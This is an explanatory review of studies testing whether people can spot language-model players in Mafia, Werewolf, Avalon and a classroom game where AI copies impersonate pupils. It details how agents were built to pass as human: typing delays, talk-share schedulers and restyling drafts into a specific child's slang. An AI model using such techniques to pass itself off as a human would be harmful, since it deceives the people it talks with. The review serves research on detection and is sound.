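# Can human players identify the AI in mixed social deduction games?

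## The games, the question and how detection is scored

A social deduction game is a game in which some players hold secret roles and the others try to find them by talking and voting. The best-known is Mafia, also widely played as Werewolf, which Dimitry Davidoff devised in Moscow in 1986. For most of its history, all the players were human. In the last few years, researchers have begun to add a language model, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, which chats under an invented name like everyone else. A game that humans and at least one AI play together in this way is a mixed game, and the AI in it is an AI impostor, whatever its role in the game.

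Detection rates, meaning the share of human answers or votes that correctly name an AI player, range from no better than guessing to almost 90%. Part of that spread comes from the scoring, because the human players' tasks differ considerably from study to study.

### How a game of Mafia runs

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) uses a very simple version of Mafia, taken from an earlier collection of human games. Ten players each receive a secret role, with two as mafia and eight as bystanders. The mafia know everyone's role, while bystanders know only their own.

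The game starts with a day phase, in which all the players chat for two and a half minutes and then must each vote to remove someone. The player with the most votes leaves, with ties broken at random, and everyone learns that player's role. At night, the mafia chat privately for a minute and then choose a bystander to kill, and everyone learns the victim's role. Then another day begins. The bystanders win once they have voted out both mafia, and the mafia win as soon as they make up at least half of the remaining players.

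The bystanders lose two players in each round they vote wrongly, one by day and one by night. In a game with two mafia and eight bystanders, three wrong votes in a row cut the bystanders to six, then four, then two, and they lose because the sides are then equal. The bystanders therefore have to learn something about who the mafia are from a few minutes of talk.

Many groups add special roles. *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (2010) mentions a Detective, who checks each night whether one chosen person is mafia, and a Nurse, who can save the night's victim if she guesses who it will be. Kao and colleagues leave these roles out, so players can win only through conversation.

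That also makes Mafia convenient for testing an AI. The whole game can be played in a text chat, so a model needs no face or voice, and players suspect each other from the start. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) chose Mafia for *Time to Talk* partly because both constant talk and total silence can look suspicious.

### Role and nature

In a mixed game, each player has a hidden role (mafia or bystander) and a hidden nature (human or AI), and neither determines the other. If an AI draws the bystander role, everything it writes about its role may be true, while a human who draws mafia has to lie from the start. A player who votes somebody out because "he keeps changing the subject" is judging his role, so her vote is not evidence that she thought he was an AI.

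Votes in an ordinary game of Mafia are about players' roles, so they don't measure whether players can identify the AI. Researchers have to ask about that separately, as Eckhaus and colleagues did after each of their Mafia games with one hidden language model. Other games make the AI players the hidden enemy, so voting against a player means accusing it of being a machine. One example is DoppelBot, a classroom game that Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting AI Impostors*.

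*Hidden in Plain Text* tested how well the mafia could be identified, although its finding that language models "blend in better" than people sounds like one about machines passing as human. Kao and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, play all ten seats in 35 games of Mafia, and compared these with 28 games between people from a set that Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero had collected. They then gave the transcripts to a second OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, and asked it to name the two mafia. They blanked out the roles that the game had revealed, and cut each transcript off after day one, day two and so on, to see how the guesses changed as evidence came in.

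The detector named at least one of the two mafia in 52.27% of the AI transcripts and 58.62% of the human ones. Picking two names at random would do so 37.77% of the time in the AI games, which had ten players, and 40.29% of the time in the human games, which were slightly smaller on average. The detector named both mafia in 8.09% of the AI games and 12.64% of the human games, compared with a little over 2% for random guessing in each. Kao and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy on AI games as a sign of better lying.

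| Transcript runs to the end of | AI games: at least one mafia named | Human games: at least one mafia named |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.43% of 35 | 46.43% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51.43% of 35 | 57.14% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 68.75% of 32 | 73.91% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78.00% of 9 | 62.50% of 8 |

This evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. The order reverses on day four, though with very few games, while the abstract describes the result as consistent across days. On day one, the detector did worse on the AI games than random guessing would have. The overall averages count the same game up to four times, once for each cut-off, and the paper has no significance test. A rough calculation puts the standard error of the six-point gap at about seven points, even on the generous assumption that every transcript is independent.

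The AI players averaged about 110 words a message and the humans about 6. Kao and colleagues considered whether the length of the AI transcripts had confused the detector, and decided that it had not, since accuracy rose as they supplied more days. This doesn't fully rule out the problem, because later days also bring more votes and deaths, which could help a detector even if long messages make detection harder.

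Even if the result holds, it is only about detecting roles. The detector never had to say which players were AI, and no game mixed humans and AI. Message length alone would probably be enough to sort the 63 games into human and AI games. The same AI players may well have been harder than humans to catch as liars but very easy to spot as machines. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf games in Chinese, also doesn't test whether AI players can be identified, because it compares the language of players in different assigned roles, and language models wrote all of it.

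### Three tasks and their chance levels

A detection rate has to be compared with its chance level, the rate that blind guessing would give in the same design. The studies of mixed games use three tasks.

The simplest task to explain is picking the one AI out of N players. Human guessers know they are human, so they rule themselves out. In a game of eight players, one of them an AI, each human has seven candidates, and a random guess is right 1 time in 7, or 14.3%. Eckhaus and colleagues calculate chance level the same way. Their games average 7.70 players, which leaves 6.70 candidates and a chance level of 14.92%.

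When a game has more than one AI, a random vote is more likely to hit one. With N players and k AIs, a human voting at random picks an AI with probability k/(N − 1). DoppelBot gives every student an AI double, so a game with three students has six players, and each student faces three AIs among five others. Chance in the opening round is therefore 60%. A 60% detection rate would be well above chance in the eight-player game, but here it is no better than guessing. Chance also changes as players leave. If the first vote removes an AI, each remaining student faces two AIs among four others, and chance falls to 50%. If it removes a human, chance rises to 75%.

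In other studies the human has to label every player. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put four participants in a chat room for three minutes and then asked each of them to name all the humans. Nobody knew how many there were. Each of the other three could be human or AI, so there were 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible answers. Di Maio and colleagues accept only the answer that is right about all three, so chance is 1 in 8, or 12.5%.

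In a room of eight, a judge would have to get all seven labels right, and the chance of doing so by coin-flipping would be 1 in 128. If the researchers marked each label separately, coin-flipping would score 50% on average in a room of any size. But 50% can be too low a baseline when most players are of one kind. If three quarters of the correct labels are "AI", a judge who always answers "AI" scores 75%. And if everyone knows that the room holds exactly one AI, the task is again to pick one player.

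In the remaining task, a judge chats with two partners, knowing that one is a person and the other a program, and says which is which. This is the modern form of Alan Turing's imitation game, and a judge who guesses at random will be right half the time. Some tests instead give the judge a single partner to label as human or machine. This is the labelling task with one label, and random guesses are again right half the time if half of the partners are machines.

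### The chance-corrected score

To compare results across tasks one can ask how much of the distance between guessing and perfection the players covered. With *d* for the detection rate and *c* for the chance level, both as fractions, the chance-corrected score is

(*d* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. Take invented numbers for the eight-player game with one AI, and say that 40% of the humans name the right player. The chance level is 1/7, or 0.143, so the score is (0.40 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.143) = 0.257 / 0.857 = 0.30. The other designs, again with invented detection rates, compare like this:

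| Task | Chance level | Detection rate (invented) | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of seven others, one AI | 14.3% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Pick one of five others, three AIs | 60% | 70% | 0.25 |
| Label three others, all must be right | 12.5% | 40% | 0.31 |
| Choose between two | 50% | 65% | 0.30 |

The raw rates run from 40% to 70%, and the highest of them goes with the lowest score.

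The score can be read as the fraction *s* of players who know for certain who the AI is, if the rest guess blindly. The detection rate would then be *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*, and solving for *s* gives back the formula. A score of 0.30, for example, would result if three players in ten knew who the AI was and the other seven guessed. Real players rarely divide this way, since most have a hunch of some strength.

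The picture fits the all-or-nothing labelling task worst. A judge who always knows the correct labels for two of her three companions and guesses the third at random gets a fully correct answer half the time. Her score is (0.5 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.43, although she knows two thirds of the labels. So a strict labelling score probably understates what people can detect, compared with the same score on a two-way choice.

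Negative scores also need care because the lowest possible score depends on the number of choices. If 10% of the players in the eight-player game name the AI, the score is −0.05, slightly worse than guessing. If nobody does, it is −0.17, the lowest possible in that game. In a choice between two, the score can fall to −1.

The same correction can be applied to detecting mafia members, as long as this is kept separate from identifying the AI. After correcting for chance, the detector in *Hidden in Plain Text* still does worse on the AI games, scoring 0.23 for naming at least one mafia member, compared with 0.31 on the human games. The correction doesn't account for the small number of games, because the formula doesn't include sample size.

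### What the players know beforehand, and whom they accuse

In disclosed play, the humans know before the game starts that an AI is among the players. Eckhaus and colleagues told their players that one of them was an AI, but not which name it was using. The students in DoppelBot knew that the purpose of the game was to find the AIs. In undisclosed play, the humans are not told that an AI is playing.

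Telling players that an AI is present creates a different test from leaving them unaware. Schumacher and colleagues note that their set-up probably put the students on alert and produced a "suspect-AI" bias, whereas people online ordinarily have a "human-default" bias and assume they are talking to a person. Games with disclosure therefore test how well people can spot an AI when they are looking for one. If fifty people each play an undisclosed game with an AI and none of them remarks on it, the detection rate is zero, but nobody was looking, and the formula for chance does not apply because nobody was guessing. If the researchers then ask each player which participant was the AI, the question reveals that there was one, and the players have to answer from memory of a chat they read with other things in mind.

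The chance level also depends on what the human players are told. If they are told "One of you is an AI" in a game of N players, each human picks one of the N − 1 others, so a random guess is right with probability 1/(N − 1). If they are told "There may be AIs here", they have to label each player as human or AI without knowing how many AIs there are, which is harder.

The alertness that helps people find machines also leads them to mistake humans for machines. A false accusation occurs when someone names a human player as the AI, and a detection rate is hard to interpret without a count of these. In an invented example, two judges each classify 50 AIs and 50 humans. The first calls 40 of the AIs machines, a detection rate of 80%, but she also calls 35 of the humans machines. The second catches only 20 of the AIs, or 40%, and accuses 2 humans. The first judge's detection rate is twice as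 high mostly because she says "machine" so often, and 35 of her 75 accusations are false, compared with 2 of 22 for the second.

When each player must name exactly one suspect, the detection rate determines the number of false accusations, because every wrong guess accuses a human. But the rate doesn't show which humans were accused. Suppose seven humans play with one AI. Two humans name the AI, and the other five all name the same human. The detection rate is 2 in 7, twice the chance level, but under majority voting, as in DoppelBot, the group votes out a human instead of the AI.

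## Mafia with one hidden language model

Eckhaus and colleagues ran Mafia games using the same agent design with two Meta language models, and human players identified the smaller model far more often. Of the people who played with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), 59.6% correctly named the AI player. Only 14.86% did so with Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion. That is about what random guessing would give, but the result comes from only 12 games.

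The full set has 33 games, 21 with the small model and 12 with the large one. The 93 participants all spoke fluent English, though not all as a first language, and played more than two games each on average. Each game had 7 to 12 players, including the AI. Two players were mafia, or three in games with more than ten players. Everyone got a new character name for each game, which made repeat players harder to recognise. Games took about 15 minutes, and the humans knew that one player was an AI. After each game, they named the player they thought was the AI. The researchers then revealed the answer and asked them to rate the AI's behaviour.

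An earlier version of the paper covers only the 21 small-model games, which 64 people played. Comparing it with the final version gives separate human averages for the two batches of games.

### How the agent works

A chatbot normally replies once each time its user writes. A group chat has no turns, so an AI player needs some way of choosing when to post. Eckhaus and colleagues split the job in two. A scheduler settles whether to post at this moment, and a generator writes the message. Each is a separate request to the same language model, and the program runs them in a loop:

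1. The program collects the context: the character's name and personality, the rules, the agent's secret role, the current time, and the chat so far with the time of every message.
2. It works out what share of the messages the agent has sent and compares this with 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of players still in the game. If the share is below 1/*n*, the scheduler's prompt urges the model to speak up. If it is above, the prompt tells the model to let others have their turn.
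3. The model answers "wait" or "send". After "wait", the loop starts again.
4. After "send", the generator receives the same context and a request for one short message.
5. The program holds the finished message back for one second per word, to imitate typing, and then posts it.

Eckhaus and colleagues print prompts from one game that show the switch in step 2. Early on, the chat history held five messages, none of them from the agent, and the program used the scheduler prompt with instructions to be as talkative as the other players. Thirteen seconds later, the agent had written two of the 11 messages (18%). This was above the threshold, which was at most 1/7 (14%) because at least seven players were active, so the program had switched to the prompt with instructions to show restraint.

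This rule pushes the agent towards an average amount of talk. Eckhaus and colleagues ranked the players in each daytime phase by how many messages they had sent, and found that those voted out were very often at the top of the ranking. They treat this as support for an agent that avoids extremes. The finding is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since accused players have to defend themselves and so write more. An agent that sends an average number of messages is probably safer in either case.

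The agent doesn't revise its pending message when new ones arrive during the typing delay, so its message can be out of date by the time it appears. Eckhaus and colleagues point out in the earlier version that people typing in a live chat have the same problem.

Eckhaus and colleagues prompted the generator to write as an outgoing person who doesn't want everyone's attention all the time. They told it to write one short, casual sentence without commas or other punctuation, match the style of the most recent messages, and not repeat anything it had already written. They also capped each message at 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), made the word choice more random and penalised repetition. They tried adding sample messages from past games to teach the style, but dropped them because the model tended to use the names of players from those samples.

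The printed prompts tell the model that it is "a bot player" and do not instruct it to pass as human. If the agent blended in, it was because its messages were short and casual and came at plausible moments.

### What the agent's messages looked like

The table compares each model with the people in the same batch of games. The human figures for the 12 large-model games are estimates based on the difference between the human averages in the two versions of the paper.

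| Average per player | People, first 21 games | Llama 3.1 8B | People, last 12 games (estimated) | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 4.19 | 10.67 | about 3.6 | 6.57 |
| Repeated messages in a game | 0.44 | 1.00 | about 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Different words used in a game | 31.56 | 66.67 | about 23 | 30.42 |
| Messages per daytime phase | 4.54 | 4.28 | under 4.23 | 2.95 |

The small model's messages were about two and a half times as long as those of the human players in its games, and the large model's were a little under twice as long. The small model also repeated itself once per game on average, with a standard deviation of 2.56. That wide a spread suggests that most games had no repeats and a few had many, and the agent must have been easy to spot in those few.

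People also had much less text to judge in the large-model games. Eckhaus and colleagues count 275 agent messages, 211 of them from the 21 small-model games. That leaves 64 for the 12 large-model games, or slightly more than five per game, compared with ten for the small model. Given the average message lengths, a human saw about 107 words from the agent in a small-model game and about 35 in a large-model game.

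Eckhaus and colleagues think the stronger model may have deliberately chosen a quieter strategy. A simpler explanation is that it answered "wait" more often when given the same prompt. The humans in those games were also quieter, and the games were shorter, averaging 3.92 day and night phases compared with 4.86.

Both models' message timing was close to that of human players. Eckhaus and colleagues measured the time between a player's message and the previous message from anyone else, and the time between successive messages by the same player. On both measures, the agents' values fell in much the same range as the human ones, with slightly less spread. But each value is one player's average over a whole game, so an agent that always posted after exactly eight seconds would get the same value as a person who alternated between two and fourteen. A human reading the chat might well notice the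 difference.

The agents won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as bystanders. This is weak evidence that they played as well as people, because a poor player can win with good teammates and there were very few games per role. If the roles were dealt at random, the large model would have been mafia in about three of its 12 games.

### How many players named the AI

Each game has as many humans guessing as there are candidates for each of them to choose from, so random guessing would produce an average of one correct answer per game, whatever the size of the group. By chance alone, the 21 small-model games should have produced about 21 correct answers and the 12 large-model games about 12.

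The small-model games had 144 places for humans. If everyone answered, about 86 people (59.6%) were right, four times as many as expected by chance.

Eckhaus and colleagues report that 14.86% of answers correctly identified the large model, but they don't give the count. The 12 games with that model had 77 places for humans, and 11/74 is the only fraction with a denominator of 77 or less that rounds to 14.86%. So it seems that 74 people answered, with 63 accusing a human and 11 correctly identifying the model, slightly fewer than expected from random guessing.

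Eckhaus and colleagues use a chance level of 14.92%, which is an average over all 33 games. The chance level is 15.6% for the large-model games, because the groups were slightly smaller, and 14.6% for the small-model games. With these separate levels, the chance-corrected score is 0.53 for the small model and −0.01 for the large one.

Eckhaus and colleagues describe some of these results more dramatically than the numbers justify. They write on their project page that people fail to identify the larger model in more than 85% of cases, which is true, but random guessing would fail in 84%. In the earlier version of the paper, which covered only the small-model games, they claimed in a heading that human players struggle to detect the agent. The evidence they gave was the 59.6% identification rate, which is four times better than chance and so doesn't show much of a struggle.

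The ratings that followed the reveal look like further support for the large model:

| Rating from 1 to 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human behaviour | 2.63 | 4.34 |
| Timing of messages | 3.19 | 4.34 |
| Relevance of messages | 2.99 | 4.42 |

Because the players gave these ratings after learning who the AI was, those who had just accused the wrong person had a reason to rate it as very human-like, and those who had spotted it had a reason not to. The similarity score therefore largely duplicates the detection rate. It also lacks a baseline, since nobody rated the human players on the same scales. The relevance score may be more informative, because a player can judge whether a message was to the point without thinking about who wrote it.

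### How much the 12 games can show

With 11 correct answers out of 74, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 8% to 25%. The true rate could be somewhat above chance but is unlikely to be far above it. Even at 25%, the chance-corrected score would be about 0.11, the score expected if one player in nine knew who the AI was and the rest guessed.

That interval is too narrow because it treats the 74 answers as independent. Everyone in a game reads the same chat, so if one player insists that Casey is the bot, others may follow. Some people also played several of the games. If answers within a game had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the 74 answers would carry about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the interval would run from 6% to 32%. With the same adjustment, the small model's interval would be 46% to 72%. The two intervals still don't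 overlap, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap between the models.

It is less clear whether model size explains this. Eckhaus and colleagues conclude that larger models are more human-like in this setting, which may be right, but the large-model games seem to have been a later batch, since the earlier version of the paper has none. The number of participants rose from 64 to 93 between versions, so at least 29 of the people in the later games were new. The large-model games were also shorter, and the agent wrote half as many messages in them. To separate the quality of the writing from its quantity, someone would have to assign models to games at random and make them post equally often.

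Experience may also have affected how well players identified the AI, though it is hard to predict whether it helped or hurt. The researchers revealed the AI after every game, so returning players had seen at least one example of how it wrote. That would help in a second game with the small model. But if any of them later played with the large model, they may have been looking for the small model's long, repetitive messages, which the large model did not write.

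Human timing is evidently not enough to hide an AI whose messages are odd in other ways. In the earlier version, Eckhaus and colleagues took the number of wrong answers as a sign that the agent's timing was fairly human. But both models used the same scheduler and typing delay and posted at roughly human intervals, and most people still caught the small one. Human timing may still be necessary, but they ran no games with a cruder agent, such as one that posts after every *n* messages, and leave that comparison for future work.

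Another reason for doubt is that the players were trying to win at Mafia, and spotting the AI didn't help them unless it was also on the other side. In one published chat, where the agent played as Peyton, a player called Adrian wonders whether Peyton is a bot. Several others join in, and one demands that Peyton prove otherwise. Then Ari, who has just told Peyton "I think you areeee", asks the group "but is Peyton mafia?", which is the question that matters for winning.

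The agent posted nothing for 38 seconds after Adrian's accusation. By then the other players were arguing about an earlier vote, and the agent's next message insulted Adrian. Eckhaus and colleagues present this as adaptive timing, in which the agent waits until attention has shifted. A simpler possible explanation is that the scheduler was already using the prompt that calls for restraint, because the agent had posted twice in seven seconds just before the accusation.

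People can clearly think about both questions in one game, but the identity of the AI was a side issue. A group whose only task was to find the AI might have identified the large model more often. The result is best taken as the detection rate for people who know that an AI is present but are busy with something else. Neither model was near the frontier when the games took place. Eckhaus and colleagues call both relatively small and say they chose them because of cost.

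### Could a computer tell the messages apart?

Eckhaus and colleagues also tested whether a simple program could tell the agent's messages from the human ones. They used BGE-M3, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They then applied linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best separates two groups.

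They report the outcome as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of messages given a label that fit it) with recall (the share of messages fitting the label that were given it). The maximum score is 1.

| The program separates | Small-model games | Large-model games |
|---|---|---|
| AI from human messages | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mafia from bystander messages | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Daytime from night-time messages | 0.91 | 0.96 |

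The large model's messages were almost perfectly separable from human ones, yet the human players couldn't tell who had written them. Eckhaus and colleagues conclude that the differences exist but humans often don't notice them.

The scores call for caution because the paper doesn't specify whether the program was scored on messages it had not seen during fitting. BGE-M3 represents each message as 1,024 numbers, and the large-model games contain only 1,035 messages. With nearly as many adjustable weights as messages, a linear method can separate almost any two groups in the data it was fitted to, even if the groups were assigned at random. This is harder with the 2,558 messages in the small-model games. If the scores do come from the fitted messages, all three should be higher for the large-model games, and they are. This is only circumstantial evidence of overfitting, since the large-model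 games may differ in other ways.

The other problem is that the two groups are so unequal. The agent wrote 64 of the 1,035 messages in the large-model games, or 6%. If people wrote the rest, a program that labels every message "human" would have 94% precision and 100% recall for that label, and so an F1 of 0.97, without finding a single AI message. Its F1 for the label "AI" would be 0. Eckhaus and colleagues don't state which label their scores refer to, or whether they averaged the two, so 0.99 could be anything from excellent to barely better than labeling every message "human".

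They also note that some participants were not native speakers of English, and that the program may have picked up the difference between their English and that of a model trained mostly on native text. The presence of non-native speakers could also have helped the agent avoid detection by the human players, because one more odd phrase attracts less attention when several people write slightly unusual English.

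The large model wrote nearly twice as many words per message as the human players, so there was a measurable difference between their messages. But the F1 scores don't establish how well a detector would do on a new game.

### Werewolf and Avalon

Researchers have put language models into several other hidden-role games with people, but usually to find out how well the models play. The experiment closest to the Mafia games used Avalon, a six-player game with four Good players and two Evil ones, in which only the Evil players know who is who. The players choose teams to go on quests, an Evil team member can secretly make a quest fail, and Good wins after three successes. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025), 44 students played 30 games. Nearly all of the games had three humans and three AI agents, with two humans playing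 Evil and the third human and all the agents playing Good.

The researchers did not tell the students that one player was an AI, and they took steps to hide it. They ran two sessions at once in the same computer room, so that each student saw six people sitting down to a six-player game. They prompted the agents to write in the informal style of a college student, without emojis. A script split the agents' replies into one-sentence messages, with pauses of five to seven seconds between them.

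Rahimirad and colleagues mention that some of the students detected non-human players during the games, but don't say how many did. They used two types of agent, one built around OpenAI's o4-mini and one called GRAIL, which combines a language model with a separate probability model for working out who is Evil. Because no participant told the two types apart, the researchers suggest that both were about equally plausible as people. This is hard to reconcile with their list of limitations, where they write that GRAIL's repetitive messages in teams of identical agents led to "easy detection by humans".

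Three copies of one agent in the same chat are likely to phrase things alike, and a person can notice that two players sound the same even if neither would seem odd alone. Players in the Mafia games didn't have this cue because Eckhaus and colleagues put only one agent in each game.

The Avalon study also collected ratings before the reveal, so hindsight could not affect them. The Evil players, who believed that everyone was human, rated how helpful comments were to the Good team. They gave GRAIL's comments 3.88 out of 5, the human Good player's 3.57 and the o4-mini agent's 2.95. So an AI can seem more useful than a person to people who don't know it is an AI. These ratings don't rule out that the AI was also easy to spot, and the students who did spot something might still have rated it highly.

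Players' opinions are less mixed in Werewolf, but there is even less data. In *Helmsman of the Masses?* (Du and Zhang, 2024), eight students each played five seven-player games in English against agents running on GLM-3, a Chinese language model. In interviews afterwards, all eight said the AI players were easy to recognise because they kept urging others to share information and never analysed the game. The students also noticed false statements, such as an accusation that player 6 had stayed silent when that player had not yet had a turn.

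Still, the agreement among the eight students in interviews can't be treated as a 100% detection rate, because Du and Zhang had explained the purpose of the experiment beforehand and each student appears to have been the only human in the game, with no other human to confuse with the AI. The students' complaints do explain why GLM-3 would have struggled in a real test. Its agents took turns and wrote several full sentences at a time, while the Mafia players wrote four-word messages.

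Other experiments mixed humans and AI in the same game but did not measure whether the humans could identify the AI. For *Strategist* (2024), ten graduate students each played Avalon with five AI agents, one game with conversation and three without, and then rated the agents on seven scales. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) reports that an AI called Deep Wolf, playing against four humans, won 29% of its games as the werewolf, while people in that role won 52%.

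*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) had the largest group of players, with 160 people. In half of its set-ups, one AI joined six humans, almost exactly as in the Mafia games. But the humans knew from the start which player was the AI, so the study didn't test whether they could identify it. The 33 Mafia games are therefore the only ones in this group with a published count of how often people identified the AI, and the chance-level result is based on about 74 answers.

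## Schoolchildren looking for AI copies of themselves

The Mafia players had little reason to care which of them was the AI, but in DoppelBot, by Schumacher and colleagues, finding the AIs is the goal of the game. Three middle-school pupils chat with three AI copies of themselves and try to vote the copies out. On the first day of play, 79.3% of the pupils' votes went to an AI. On the second day 86.7% did, although by then the copies wrote more like the pupils. Both rates are less impressive than they look, because half the players are AIs and each pupil can easily recognise one of them.

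### How the game runs

Students at the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA) built the game in early 2025. *Spring 2025 AI Expo* (Martin, Sanusi and Tagare, 2025) lists it among eight new systems for teaching children about AI. In a pilot, 29 pupils tried it at an after-school event. The detection rates come from a four-day summer camp for 33 pupils, described in *AI for Everyone* (2026). The campers were in or about to enter sixth to eighth grade, so they were roughly 11 to 14 years old.

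The pupils sit at laptops, can't see each other's screens, and may not talk or gesture. Each fills in a form with a name, school grade, favourite animal, hobby and fun fact, and the program gives these details to the AI copy of that pupil. Every player, human or AI, then appears in the chat under a random code name such as Tiger or Fish. The copy claims to be the pupil, so two players may both insist they are Carlos.

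A round lasts 100 seconds. It opens with a question that everyone must answer, such as which superpower they would choose, and then the players chat freely. Afterwards each pupil votes for a player she thinks is an AI. A player leaves the game only if a majority votes for them, which takes two votes when three pupils are voting.

The game lasts three rounds and has three AI copies, so the pupils win only if they remove an AI in every round. They also get less information during play than Mafia players, who learn the role of everyone they vote out, because DoppelBot does not reveal who was human until the end.

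### How the copies write

All the copies ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each time anyone posted a message, the program took every copy through up to three steps:

1. **Decide to respond.** The model receives the rules, the pupil's details and the whole chat, and answers "respond" or "stay silent" with a reason. The prompt gives being asked a question, being accused and being impersonated as common reasons to respond.
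2. **Draft.** If the answer was "respond", the model gets its own reason back and writes a message of one to ten words. It can defend itself, accuse someone, ask something, introduce itself or answer the opening question.
3. **Restyle.** The model receives the draft together with the messages that the real pupil has sent so far, and rewrites the draft to match that pupil's spelling, capitals and punctuation. If the pupil has written very little, it falls back on lower case, no punctuation and the occasional typo.

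Schumacher and colleagues give the example of a draft reading "No, I am the real Carlos", which becomes "nah fam its me fr fr".

The published procedure includes no typing delay for the copies and no rule keeping them to an average share of the conversation. The agent that Eckhaus and colleagues built for Mafia had both. One pupil noticed that a copy's message insisting it was the real one appeared faster than anybody could type. The Mafia agent's prompt also described it as a bot, while DoppelBot's describes the model as one of the three humans.

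On day 2, the pupils first answered worksheet questions, such as which slang they used a lot and which two or three topics they talked about most. The program used the answers to make the copies more personal. This is still much less information than the archive of messages that a system imitating one particular adult can use.

Schumacher and colleagues checked whether the worksheets worked by comparing each pupil's messages with those of the pupil's copy on four measures of similarity. Two count shared words or word sequences, one compares meaning, and one compares features such as emotion and self-reference. All four rose from day 1 to day 2. Several pupils also noticed the change. One had written "Lebron" with extra n's and saw the copy use the same number of n's.

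The copies still wrote quite differently from the children. Across all the games, AI messages averaged about 33 characters and human messages fewer than 9. The three pupils together sent about 53 messages a game, and the three copies about 28. The children wrote "cuz", "ur" and "idk" and used more exclamation marks and question marks. The copies used more adverbs and sounded more certain.

### What a guess is worth

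The chance level in DoppelBot starts at 60%. If the group removes an AI in each round, it falls to 50% and then to 33%, averaging 48% over the three rounds. Removing a classmate first raises the chance level to 75%, so a mistake in one round makes it easier to score well in the next.

Mistakes of that kind were probably uncommon. The message totals imply about 25 games. With three pupils voting three times in each, there could be at most 225 votes, and Schumacher and colleagues analysed 215. If those votes come from the same games, no more than ten pupils can have left before the final vote.

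If the chance level is 60% on both days, the chance-corrected score is 0.48 for day 1 and 0.67 for day 2. If the chance level is 48%, the scores are 0.60 and 0.75. By this measure, the pupils did much better than guessing on both days.

But blind guessing is too low a standard here, because a pupil named Carlos who sees another player claim to be Carlos has found an AI without having to judge how it writes. Schumacher and colleagues say that pupils can easily recognise their own copies but find the others harder to recognise. The table shows what would happen if each pupil recognised her own copy, voted for it until it left the game, and then guessed blindly.

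| AIs already out | Everyone guesses | Pupils recognise only their own copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| One | 50% | 83% |
| Two | 33% | 56% |
| Average | 48% | 80% |

In the second row, for example, two pupils still have a copy to vote for and are certain to be right. The third faces two AIs among four other players, so is right half the time. The average is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 83%.

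The average of 80% is almost exactly what the pupils achieved on day 1, so they could have achieved that result by spotting an AI only when it claimed to be them. The day 2 result is seven points higher, so they may also have had a slight ability to spot other AIs.

The real games can't have gone quite like this. If all three pupils voted for their own copies, the votes would split three ways and nobody would leave. The pupils can remove an AI only if at least one of them votes for a classmate's copy, either because she has spotted it or because she believes the classmate. So the pupils had good reason not to vote for their own copies, the only players they could be certain were AIs, and those who correctly picked another AI deserve more credit than they get in the table.

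Counting votes against a pupil's own copy separately from votes against the other copies would settle this. Schumacher and colleagues don't report that split, or how many groups won. Without it, the 86.7% is best understood as the success rate of children who each knew one answer from the start, their own copy, and could discuss the rest.

### How much the pupils improved

The rise of 7.4 points between the two days has a *p*-value of .10, so a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if nothing had changed. Researchers usually want one in twenty or less. A rough calculation, which assumes that the 215 votes were independent and split evenly between the days, puts the rise at about one and a half standard errors, which also falls short of the usual threshold.

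Schumacher and colleagues also considered whether day 2 was easier. Two of the researchers read the full transcripts afterwards and identified the AIs with 91.9% accuracy for day 1 and 92.3% for day 2. They had no time limit and knew the game well, so it wouldn't be fair to expect the same accuracy from the children. The similar results for both days suggest that the copies had not become easier to spot, at least for an experienced reader. However, accuracy of about 92% on day 1 left little room for improvement even if the task had become easier.

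One pupil said day 2 was easier because they knew which patterns to look for, while another found it harder because the copies sounded like the people they were imitating.

Practice may well have helped, as it does in some other detection tasks, but the pupils were also learning about AI between the two games. They were at a camp about AI where, according to UTSA's news report *The perfect snack and lessons in AI* (2025), they learned how AI imitates natural language and looked at how it can generate or alter images, audio and video.

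The worksheets may have helped the pupils too. They made the copies' language more like the children's, but they also gave each copy more facts to bring up. One pupil found the copies very easy to spot because they talked about everything the children had told them and nothing else. The pupil added that friends wouldn't announce a favourite thing that everyone already knew about. Separating these explanations would have required another group that played twice without worksheets in between.

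### What the regression adds

Schumacher and colleagues fitted a regression to the 215 votes to see which factors were associated with a correct vote. It accounts for the round, the day, the number of players left and differences in skill between pupils. On day 1, votes became more accurate from round to round. On day 2, accuracy started higher and then stayed roughly flat. The researchers take this as a sign that the pupils remembered how the AIs behaved and so had less to learn during the game on day 2.

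The pupils were also right more often when more players remained. The researchers don't connect this with the chance level, but they probably should. Most votes went to AIs, so most of the players who left were presumably AIs, and each AI that left made a random vote less likely to land on an AI.

The regression's intercept, its estimate before the other effects are added, is 0.467 in log-odds. This corresponds to odds of *e*^0.467, or about 1.6 to 1, and a probability of 61%. That is close to the first round's chance level of 60%, which might suggest, but does not establish, that the children began by guessing.

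The coding of the variables doesn't support that. The intercept describes a vote at the start of a day 1 game with an average number of players left. No such vote took place, because all six players are there at the start and the average over a game is lower. If the average was five, the estimate for a real first vote has to include the effect of one extra player, which brings it to 75% if the researchers numbered the first round 0, or 73% if they numbered it 1. They don't say which they did, but both estimates are well above chance.

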